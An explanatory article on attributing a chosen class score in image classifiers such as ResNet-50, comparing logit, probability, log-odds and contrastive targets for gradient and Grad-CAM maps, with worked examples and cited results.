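# Explaining image classifiers by attributing the score of a chosen class

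## What does a ResNet-50 compute, and what is an attribution?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on labelled examples. A trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular photograph scored highly for "greyhound". Attribution methods have the narrower aim of giving each part of the picture a number for its contribution to one chosen category's score. Drawn in colour over the picture, these numbers form a heatmap called an attribution map or saliency map.

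Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes ImageNet classification as the dominant benchmark for visual attribution. ResNet-50 is a common choice of network. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

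### From pixels to 1,000 logits

A colour photograph reaches the computer as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The *resnet50* documentation page of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, describes how the software prepares the image. It shrinks the image, cuts out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. It then normalises each colour by subtracting a mean (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and dividing by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, in the same order). The result is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which we call $x$. After normalisation, zero stands for the average colour, a dull grey, while a black pixel has a red value of about −2.12.

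The network's main operation is the convolution. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides over the input, and at each position the network computes the weighted sum of the numbers under it. Each filter produces one grid of outputs, called a feature map, which is one channel of the layer. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time, so it turns the image into 64 feature maps of 112 by 112.

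Batch normalisation follows every convolution. It rescales and shifts each channel by amounts that are fixed after training. ReLU usually comes next and replaces every negative number with zero. It is a large part of why attribution is hard. If a network consisted only of convolutions, constant rescalings and averages, each class score would be a weighted sum of the input numbers, and a pixel's contribution would be its weight times its value. With ReLU, the effect of one pixel depends on the other pixels, because they affect which values are set to zero.

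Sixteen blocks follow the first layer and a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window. Each block has three convolutions: a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3 by 3 convolution, and another 1 by 1 convolution that raises the number again. A residual or "skip" connection adds the block's input $u$ to the output of these convolutions, $y = F(u) + u$, before a last ReLU. (Where the block changes the size of the maps, a further 1 by 1 convolution resizes $u$ first.) He et al. added these connections because, without them, a 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, 28.54% against 27.94%. The deeper network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the reason. With the connections, it made fewer errors than the 18-layer network, 25.03% against 27.88%.

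| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | – | 64 | 112 × 112 |
| Max pooling | – | 64 | 56 × 56 |
| Second stage | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| Third stage | 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 |
| Fourth stage | 6 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 |
| Fifth stage | 3 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 |

Sixteen blocks of three convolutions make 48 layers; the first convolution and the final layer bring the count to fifty.

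The bottom row of the table matters most for what follows. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th of the 2,048 final feature maps and $A^k_{ij}$ for the value in one of its 49 cells. Each cell corresponds in position to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, although its value depends on a far larger area of the image. Because a ReLU comes last, no cell is negative. Global average pooling now replaces each map by its mean, which throws away the information about where in the image the activation was, and a linear layer combines the 2,048 means into one score per class:

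$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Here $w_k^c$ is the last-layer weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The score $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and can be any real number. Each image has 1,000 logits, one per class.

To get probabilities, one applies the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

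With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Every logit appears in the denominator, so $p_c$ can fall while $z_c$ stays the same. Adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged (shift invariance). He and colleagues list softmax as the last step of the network, but PyTorch's version outputs the logits and the user applies softmax.

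The gradient of $z_c$ with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 slopes $\partial z_c / \partial x_i$, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that number increases very slightly and the others stay the same. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers.

### One architecture, several networks

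"ResNet-50" refers to an architecture, the arrangement of layers above, and does not specify the values of the weights. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights, each with 25,557,032 parameters. With the older set, V1, the labelled class gets the highest score on 76.13% of the validation images. With the newer V2, now the default, this rises to 80.858%.

Training accounts for nearly all of the difference. According to PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021), the V1 recipe makes 90 passes over the training images and the V2 recipe makes 600. The V2 recipe also sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, and it blends pairs of training images and their labels. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) independently did much the same. They reached 80.4% accuracy without changing the architecture, compared with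 75.3% for the original recipe. Their recipe also uses a different loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual loss compares the softmax probabilities with the label, whereas theirs treats the 1,000 classes as separate yes-or-no questions. This change can also affect how attribution maps differ between classes.

Readers therefore need to know which weights a paper used for its "ResNet-50" maps. Image preparation can vary even with the same weights. PyTorch pairs the V2 weights with a resize to 232 pixels before the crop, but *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) uses them with the older resize to 256. The difference probably matters little here, since PyTorch reports that the smaller size improves accuracy by about 0.2 points.

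### Attribution and the choice of target

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition that later tutorials repeat almost unchanged. A network takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and produces $C$ outputs. For a chosen output $c$, an attribution method returns $N$ numbers $R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N$, where $R^c_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to output $c$. These numbers, arranged in the shape of the image, form the map, which is usually coloured red where the input raises the output and blue where it lowers it.

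An attribution thus depends on the network, the image and the chosen output. Discussions of heatmaps often leave out the chosen output. The review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) even treats a classifier as having a single output, the label it returns. For ResNet-50, this hides the choice of which output to explain, because the network has 1,000 outputs and a method can produce 1,000 different maps for the same photograph.

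The user chooses a class by entering its index, and the chosen class is called the target class. PyTorch's class list begins with tench, goldfish and great white shark, so index 0 selects the tench and index 2 selects the shark, regardless of what the photograph shows or what the network predicted.

Researchers do not agree on which class's score to explain by default. Ancona and colleagues describe the correct class as the usual choice, while Gu and colleagues describe the task as explaining the top prediction. Murphy and Shrestha use the correct class if the network gives it a probability above 0.05, and the top prediction otherwise. These rules pick the same class on most images. With the V2 weights, the correct class and the top prediction differ on about 19% of the validation set, and those are often the images people want explained.

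When a network misclassifies an image, it makes sense to compute maps for both the predicted class and the correct one. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced one of the best-known methods, gives an example from VGG-16, an older convolutional network that classified a photograph labelled "volcano" as "sandbar". The map for "sandbar" covered the foreground, while the map for "volcano" still marked the volcano. Together the maps suggest that the network had detected evidence for the right answer but gave more weight to something else in the picture, which the "sandbar" map alone would not have shown.

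The target class doesn't have to appear in the image. The network computes a logit for every class on every image, so there is always a score to attribute. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) use this in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* to compare the map for the highest-scoring class with the map for the lowest-scoring one.

### Compared with what?

Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents absent information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies the baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When we say that something caused an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The paper proposes a black image as the baseline for object recognition. Others use a blurred or grey image. Code that fills the normalised input with zeros uses a grey baseline, even if its author didn't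 intend it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a toy function to show how much attributions depend on the baseline. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and take the input (1, 1), where $f = 1$. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), the two features contribute equally, so each gets ½. Relative to (1, 0), only the second feature has changed, so it gets 1 and the first gets 0. In both cases the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Both attributions are valid, but they compare the input with different baselines, so readers can't tell which comparison a heatmap shows if its caption omits the baseline.

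### Neither an outline of the object nor a wiring diagram

A map for "greyhound" should mark the pixels that contributed to the score, and the network may well use something other than the greyhound. Finding the object is a different task, called localisation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly, where their method also marked pixels on the leaf. If leaves help the network to recognise butterflies, those pixels belong in the map. Li and colleagues point out that a good map also doesn't have to cover the whole object, since a few distinctive parts may have been enough for the score.

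In the chapter *Saliency Maps* of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, but the Grad-CAM map highlighted only the area of the book. The network may have relied on the book, or the map may be misleading. No one has a list of the pixels the network used to check the map against. Murphy and Shrestha therefore measure two things separately: how the target logit responds when they remove or restore the highlighted pixels, and what share of the positive attribution falls inside the object's outline. Only the first tests faithfulness, which is how well the attribution reflects what the network uses.

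A map also does not give a causal account of the network's inner steps. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that most attribution methods, including those based on gradients, measure associations relative to a chosen reference rather than causal effects. That seems a bit strict, because anyone can rerun the network on an edited picture, and covering the dog's head and computing the logit again is an intervention, at least on the input. Attributions are more clearly limited in what they show about the inside of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every possible input receive identical attributions, even if they compute those outputs differently. A method that meets this requirement cannot tell the two mechanisms apart. Some methods fail it because they use internal quantities, but they still produce one number per pixel or region,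 and no one can recover from those numbers which channel in which layer did what.

### Three ways to get the numbers

One family of methods starts at the target logit and passes gradients, or shares of the score itself, backwards through the layers to the pixels. Another adds up the feature maps $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer, using weights specific to the target class, and stretches the 7 by 7 result over the image. The third covers, blurs or replaces parts of the image, runs the network again and records how the target's score changes.

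The groups overlap. Grad-CAM takes its weights for the feature maps from gradients, so Molnar's textbook places it with the gradient methods. The groups differ more clearly in how much computation they need. Tracing the score back through the network takes one forward and one backward pass, or a modest number of such passes, regardless of the number of pixels. Hiding parts of the image requires a new run for each part or combination of parts, and Ancona and colleagues mention a method of this kind that took up to hours for a single image.

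## Which output should be explained: the logit, the probability or a difference between classes?

A user who has picked "volcano" as the target class still has to choose whether to explain its logit, its probability, or the amount by which its logit exceeds that of another class, such as "sandbar". These choices can give different maps for the same class and photograph, sometimes with opposite signs.

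Wang and Wang (2022) complain in *Why Not Other Classes?* that researchers seldom distinguish between the logit and the probability. PyTorch's classifiers usually output logits, so people often apply integrated gradients to logits, although Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method for probabilities.

### Shift invariance

The case against the logit starts from a short calculation. Add an amount $t$ to every logit, and the probability of class $c$ becomes

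$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t}}=\frac{e^{t}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{t}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_c$$

The factor $e^t$ cancels as long as $t$ is the same for every class, even if it differs between images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, therefore replace $t$ with an arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the image. The logits become $z_c + g$ and their gradients become $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$, but every probability stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

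To see how this affects a map, suppose an image has two regions, a network has two classes, and each logit is the sum of the regions' contributions. Suppose we then add 10 to the right region's contribution to each logit and leave the left region's contributions unchanged.

| | Left | Right | Logit | Left, shifted | Right, shifted | Logit, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
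| Class B | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| A minus B | +4 | −2 | +2 | +4 | −2 | +2 |

Before the shift, the two regions have similar attributions in the map for A's logit. Afterwards, the right region accounts for almost three quarters of the score. The shift doesn't change the probability of A, which is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, or the values in the difference map, which are +4 and −2.

The difference map also gives the right region the correct sign. Covering that region, so that it contributes nothing to either class, changes the logits to 5 and 1 and raises the probability of A to 0.98. Covering the left region instead changes the logits to 4 and 6 and lowers the probability to 0.12. The right region adds to A's logit but adds more to B's, so it lowers the probability of A.

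Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations of all channels in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This left the probabilities unchanged. The highlighted region in Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits moved to the upper left corner of the picture, whether the target was a soccer ball, a "maze" in the lines drawn on the grass, or a dog in another photograph. The highlighted region stayed in place in maps computed from the probabilities.

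Further training would not repair the altered network, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to the added amount is therefore zero. Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures, but it follows from the algebra that the probabilities are unchanged for every image. They note that anyone with access to a model repository could plant such a change, and that comparing predictions would not reveal it.

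In ResNet-50, editing the last layer's weights can produce the same effect. Oh and Noh's *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes adding the same constant to every class's weight for one feature map, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes that feature map more prominent in the heatmaps. The paper also describes a problem with signs. Suppose a feature map has weight −1 for class A and −5 for class B. When the feature is active, it favours A over B, yet it appears as negative evidence in A's logit map.

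### Why logit gradients look meaningful anyway

If logit gradients can be anything, it is odd that in ordinary networks they tend to pick out relevant parts of the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading the classifier as an implicit model of what images look like. Define a joint density over images and classes,

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal one. Dividing by the sum over classes, as Bayes' rule requires, gives back the softmax probability of $c$ given $x$. If all classes are equally common, $\nabla z_c$ is the gradient of $\log p(x \mid c)$. It points in the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class $c$, according to this implicit density. Adding $g(x)$ to the logits multiplies the density of the image by $e^{g(x)}$ for all classes alike (up to the constant $Z$). That changes how likely the picture is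 overall but not which class it probably belongs to.

They hypothesize that logit gradients look sensible when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. They tested this with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. An extra training penalty, called score matching, brought the implicit density closer to the data distribution. The gradients became more structured and explanatory as alignment improved, and less so as it worsened. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%.

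This supports a link between alignment and readable gradients. Their suggestion that ordinary training produces some alignment by accident remains a conjecture. If they are right, a logit map for "greyhound" shows what makes the photograph a typical greyhound picture, which may differ from what made the network prefer "greyhound" to "whippet". They conclude that tests that delete pixels should record the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit measures the implicit density.

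The way a ResNet-50 is normally trained also makes arbitrary shifts rare. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_c$ for the correct class $c$. Its derivative with respect to logit $j$ is $p_j - 1$ for the correct class and $p_j$ for the others, and these derivatives add up to zero. The loss therefore never changes the sum, over all classes, of the last-layer weights attached to a given feature map. Those weights start as small random numbers with an average close to zero. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls the average even closer to zero.

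As a result, the average of the 1,000 logits should be almost the same for every image, and each logit should be close to its difference from that average. The training procedure determines $g$, even though the predictions do not. Weight decay would not remove the corner connection in the altered VGG19, because the connection's multiplier of 10 is a constant, not a trained weight.

### The gradient of the probability

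Probabilities do not have the shift problem, and their gradient shows why. Differentiating softmax gives $\partial p_c/\partial z_c = p_c(1-p_c)$ for the target's own logit and $\partial p_c/\partial z_j = -p_c\,p_j$ for any other class. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big[\nabla z_c - \sum_{j\neq c}\alpha_j \nabla z_j\Big], \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one because they are the probabilities that softmax would give the other classes if the target class were left out. The bracket is therefore the target's gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients, in which classes with higher logits count more. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to both the target's gradient and the average, so $\nabla g$ cancels.

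Wang and Wang call the bracket the weighted contrast. They show that it applies to several methods besides plain gradients, including Grad-CAM without its final step of discarding negative values. Starting the backward pass at the probability instead of the logit gives the same map, up to a scale factor, without computing 1,000 maps and subtracting them.

Their opening example is a photograph of a seabird that a network considers a northern fulmar with probability 0.731 and a black-footed albatross with probability 0.221. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for both classes highlight the bird, so they reveal little about what separates the two. Blurring the pixels with negative values in the albatross map should raise the albatross probability. This blurring reduced it to 0.013 with the logit map but raised it to 0.835 with the contrastive map.

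Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. In one, they changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by each explanation. Across nine networks, changing the pixels along either the weighted contrast or the contrast with the strongest rival raised the target's probability and the accuracy. Changing them along the plain logit gradient raised the logit.

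Another experiment used a VGG-16 network that they had trained further on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They kept only the pixels with positive values in a Grad-CAM map, or only those with negative values, and blurred the rest. They then measured the target's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. The average shares were:

| Photographs and target class | Unedited | Positive kept, logit map | Positive kept, probability map | Negative kept, logit map | Negative kept, probability map |
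|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second class above 0.1, top class as target | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class above 0.1, second class as target | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |
| Second class below 0.1, top class as target | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.442 | 0.351 |

The middle row is the most informative. Pixels with negative values should be evidence against the second class, so keeping only those pixels should lower that class's share. Keeping only the logit map's negative pixels instead raised the share from 0.288 to 0.402, while keeping only the probability map's negative pixels lowered it to 0.199.

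In the bottom row, the choice hardly matters for the positive pixels. The second class had an average probability of about 0.01 on these photographs. When no other class has a high probability, the weighted average spreads over many classes whose gradients largely cancel, so the result is close to the logit gradient. Eriksson and colleagues give much the same explanation. Wang and Wang excluded such photographs, so their results apply to cases where the network gives more than one class a substantial probability.

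In their reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues also criticize the original, saying it is hardly surprising that a map made from the probability does better when both papers judge the maps by changes in probability. This objection is nearly decisive for the nudging experiment, because a small step along the gradient of the probability raises the probability almost by definition. Blurring large areas is a fairer test, because the gradient does not guarantee how the probability will change.

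They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, which had much smaller negative areas than theirs. The original paper does not describe how the heatmaps were drawn. It also reported a limit of 0.001 for the nudges, but the experiments had used 0.003. Explaining the probability was not a new idea, and they thought the paper's contribution was to prove that doing so gives a weighted contrast.

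### High confidence and the log-odds

The factor in front of the bracket, $p_c(1-p_c)$, causes a separate problem because it shrinks the gradient as $p_c$ approaches 1. It is 0.25 when $p_c = 0.5$ and about 0.001 when $p_c = 0.999$, so the same contrast produces a gradient 250 times smaller. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) reports an extreme case in which ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, assigned a photograph to "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The Grad-CAM map of the probability failed to mark the animal, while the map of the logit marked it correctly.

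In exact arithmetic, a small factor would only make the map fainter, and rescaling the colours would restore it. But computers usually run these networks in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds $1 - 10^{-15}$ to 1. The term $1 - p_c$ then becomes zero, which removes the target's own gradient from the calculation.

The log-odds avoid this. They are the logarithm of the probability of the target divided by the probability of everything else:

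$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{j\neq c}e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the right-hand side is the bracket from before, without the factor. It contrasts the target with the same rivals, in the same proportions, at any level of confidence. Computing the score from the logits, as on the right, avoids the rounding problem that returns if $1 - p_c$ is computed first.

The log-probability, $\log p_c$, is a compromise between the logit and the probability. Its gradient is $(1-p_c)$ times the difference between the gradient of class $c$'s logit and the probability-weighted average of the other logits' gradients. The map therefore stays strong for classes the network considers unlikely, but the gradient still vanishes when the network confidently predicts $c$.

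On a single image, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by a positive factor, so their rescaled heatmaps should look the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compared the probability with the log-probability and found that the Grad-CAM maps were almost indistinguishable. They did see a difference with RSI Grad-CAM, which sums gradients at many points between a baseline and the image. This is expected, because the factor changes from point to point and so weights the points differently in the sum.

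Lerma and Lucas mostly favour probabilities because training uses them. For a correctly classified image, the loss is $L = -\log p_c$ and its gradient is $-\nabla p_c / p_c$, so the target's probability is enough to determine how the input affects the loss. Computing the same gradient from logits would require the gradients of all the classes. (Their formula for $p_c$ in terms of the loss has a sign error in the exponent; it should be $p_c = e^{-L}$.) They make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM, which use a single gradient and may do better with logits when the network is confident. They recommend probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients.

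*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a result that fits this recommendation. Switching its method from probabilities to logits lowered DiffID, a score for how well a map picks out the pixels that matter, in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.1287 on average. The paper attributes the drop to logits saturating and their gradients vanishing. That seems backwards, since softmax is what flattens out at high confidence. A likelier reason is that tests of this kind usually measure the probability, which gives maps made from it an advantage.

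### Which rivals should count?

The log-odds weight the rivals by their probability, but there are other options. To compare them, we can add a class C to the earlier example, with a contribution of 5 from the left region and 0 from the right. The logits of A, B and C are then 9, 7 and 5, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The table gives the map for class A under each choice. Each number is the sum of the three classes' contributions, each weighted by how fast the chosen quantity changes with that class's logit. The last column shows the map after adding 0 and 10 to every class, as before.

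| Quantity explained | Question it answers | Left, right | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | What raises A's own score? | 5, 4 | 5, 14 |
| Probability of A | What raises A's probability? | 0.41, −0.15 | unchanged |
| Log-probability of A | What lowers the training loss if A is correct? | 0.47, −0.17 | unchanged |
| Log-odds of A | Why A and not its likely rivals? | 3.52, −1.28 | unchanged |
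| A minus B | Why A and not B? | 4, −2 | unchanged |
| A minus C | Why A and not C? | 0, 4 | unchanged |
| A minus the mean of B and C | Why A and not an average class? | 2, 1 | unchanged |
| Logit plus log-probability (ReST) | No single question | 5.47, 3.83 | 5.47, 13.83 |

The right region counts against A when the foil is B and in favour of A when the foil is C, and both answers are correct. A single foil is the clearest choice when the user has a particular alternative in mind, as with the photograph labelled "volcano" that VGG-16 called "sandbar". The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is shift-invariant and does not saturate under softmax, but it ignores the other 998 classes.

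Averaging over all the other classes treats "tench" and "whippet" as equally important rivals of "greyhound". In the table, the average hides that the right region favours A's only serious competitor. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) nevertheless recommends the average as the default for ImageNet. The method applies Grad-CAM to the target logit minus the mean, maximum or log-sum-exp of the other logits. The log-sum-exp version equals the log-odds plus a constant, so it produces the same map as the log-odds.

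Piland and colleagues compared the three versions with ordinary Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, with all maps scaled from 0 to 1. On the ResNet, the mean squared difference from Grad-CAM was below 0.001 for the mean version, 0.086 for the maximum and 0.066 for the log-sum-exp. They consider the close match an advantage of the mean version, since it can replace Grad-CAM without altering the maps. But the match also implies that, on a normal network, the mean version adds almost no information to the logit map. This is to be expected, because cross-entropy training already leaves each logit close to its difference from the average logit.

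The mean version is more useful when someone has tampered with the network. Piland and colleagues trained each network for one more pass over the data, with a penalty that pushed its maps towards the edges of the picture, and measured how much the maps changed. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.232, against 0.057 for the mean version and 0.080 for the log-sum-exp version. But this protection is not reliable. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the mean version changed slightly more than Grad-CAM (0.115 against 0.111), and the log-sum-exp version changed least, by 0.081. A shift common to all the logits does not affect contrasts, but further training can alter a network in many other ways.

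They also defend the mean on statistical grounds. With many classes, the log-sum-exp depends mainly on the largest rival logit, so it varies more from image to image than the mean does. They treat the rival logits as independent random draws, but in practice the strongest rival is often a class that resembles the target, and a person looking at an uncertain prediction probably wants to know about that class.

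Cai instead adds the logit and the log-probability to get a score called ReST. The resulting map is the logit map plus a sum of its differences from the other classes' maps, each weighted by that class's probability. When the network is very confident in the chosen class, the weighted differences become small and the logit map remains, so the axolotl stays visible. When another class also has a high probability, the differences help separate the two. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also marked the boxer dog, but the ReST map did not.

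Cai presents ReST as avoiding the drawbacks of both scores. ReST does avoid the vanishing gradient, but it is not shift invariant because the sum still includes the logit. In the last row of the table, ReST's map rises from 3.83 to 13.83 in the right region. The log-odds would fix both problems with a single quantity.

ContrastiveCAMs, the most recent of these proposals, keep the rivals separate. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, start from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose map $\mathcal{A}_k$ for class $k$ adds up to that class's logit. For every pair of classes they define

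$$\mathcal{C}_{(k,k')} = \mathcal{A}_k - \mathcal{A}_{k'}$$

The explanation of class $k$ is the set of these maps, one for each $k'$. A summary version subtracts the average of all the classes' maps from $\mathcal{A}_k$.

They prove what they call uniqueness: if someone adds the same map $M$ to every class's HiResCAM, all the ContrastiveCAMs stay the same. The name promises more than the result, which removes one kind of arbitrariness and does not show that every reasonable method would arrive at the same map. They also prove that the pairwise maps determine the probability. Let $s_{k'}$ be the sum of all the cells in $\mathcal{C}_{(k,k')}$. Then

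$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} e^{-s_{k'}}}$$

In the three-class example, the sums for A against A, B and C are 0, 2 and 4, and the formula correctly gives A's probability as $1/(1+e^{-2}+e^{-4}) \approx 0.867$. No single logit map is enough for this calculation. The proof assumes a last layer without the constants $b_c$, so for a standard ResNet-50 one has to add $b_k - b_{k'}$ to each sum.

This approach produces 999 non-trivial maps per class, and few people will look at more than a handful. The summary version is a single map, but it again compares the target with an average class and no longer determines the probability.

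### When the logit is the right choice

The logit has two advantages over the probability: it does not saturate under softmax, and it does not depend on which other classes the model includes. Deleting "boxer" from a trained ResNet-50's last layer does not change the logit of "tiger cat" or its map, but it may change the probability map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the probability map for the cat can mark the dog as negative because the dog supports a competing class. Someone who wants to know what raised the cat's score, regardless of what else is in the picture, may reasonably prefer the logit.

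A defender of logits can also answer the VGG19 experiment by pointing out that the altered network computes different logits, which depend on the top-left corner, so the logit map explains them correctly. The disagreement is about what counts as the network's output. Lerma and Lucas argue that it must be the probabilities, since the loss compares those with the labels. (Some software computes the loss directly from the logits, but it applies softmax internally.) Their argument seems right for questions about why the network chose one class over another, but weaker when a user wants to study how the network builds up a particular score.

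Logits are attractive for similar reasons in work on language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses them to avoid vanishing gradients but acknowledges that logits miss some mechanisms that suppress competing answers.

The objection from shift invariance does not apply to networks without softmax, such as those trained with the yes-or-no loss of Wightman and colleagues. These networks turn each logit into a probability separately, using the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z_c})$, so adding 10 to every logit would change every probability. Each logit is already the log-odds of "yes" against "no", so there is no need to subtract anything from it.

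## What does the gradient at the pixels show?

The simplest map for explaining a chosen score is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed such maps for ImageNet classifiers, and many later methods modify its approach.

They start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly it affects the logit. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

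$$z_c(x) \approx z_c(x_0) + \sum_i \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,(x_i - x_{0,i})$$

The slopes now serve as the weights. To compute them for ResNet-50, one runs the image forward, keeps the intermediate values and picks a target logit $z_c$. The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 at the target logit and 0 at the other 999. Because of global average pooling, each of the 49 cells in feature map $k$ receives a gradient of $w_k^c/49$. The gradient then passes back through the convolutions, which use the same weights as in the forward pass. At each ReLU, it continues where the forward input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. At each skip connection, the gradients from the two branches add up. A single backward pass gives every pixel three slopes, one for each colour.

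### From three slopes to one number

A heatmap needs one number per pixel. Suppose a pixel's slopes are 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue. The largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues use, is 0.05. The sum of the absolute values is 0.08, and the signed sum is −0.02.

Each of the three numbers correctly describes a different change to the pixel. If only one channel changes by a tiny amount $\delta$, the logit changes by at most $0.05\delta$. If all three change by $\delta$, each in either direction, the logit changes by at most $0.08\delta$. If all three increase by $\delta$, making the pixel lighter, the logit falls by $0.02\delta$. The choice of number can also change how pixels rank. A pixel with slopes of 0.05, 0 and 0 ranks above one with three slopes of 0.03 by largest absolute value, but below it by sum.

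Dropping the gradient's sign loses information, but the sign is hard to interpret in photographs. For example, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* that making a ball's pixels lighter may help the classifier if the ball is white on a dark background, but hurt if it is dark on a bright one. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. They also cap the values at about the 99th percentile before colouring the map, because a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest would otherwise look black.

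### Sensitivity is not contribution

The gradient at a pixel measures the effect of a tiny change to it, which can differ completely from the effect of removing it. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and setting $x$ to zero reduces it to zero. The feature therefore accounts for the whole output, but the gradient gives it no attribution because the slope at $x = 2$ is zero. This problem is called saturation, and it is the main reason for methods such as integrated gradients, which compare the image with a baseline.

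Conversely, a pixel that already has the baseline's grey value may have a steep slope, although replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. Sarpong and Commey aptly describe saturation as a case of using a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

Even so, steep slopes often fall on the object, so the maps contain information about where it is. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to start a colour-based segmentation and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained without any bounding boxes.

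### Why the maps look noisy

On an ordinary network, a gradient map usually looks like scattered specks, somewhat denser around the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the specks appear because the slopes fluctuate with very small changes to the image, though they might also accurately show that the network responds to scattered pixels. They tracked one pixel's slopes while gradually changing a photograph into a slightly altered copy that looked the same to people. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes changed sharply.

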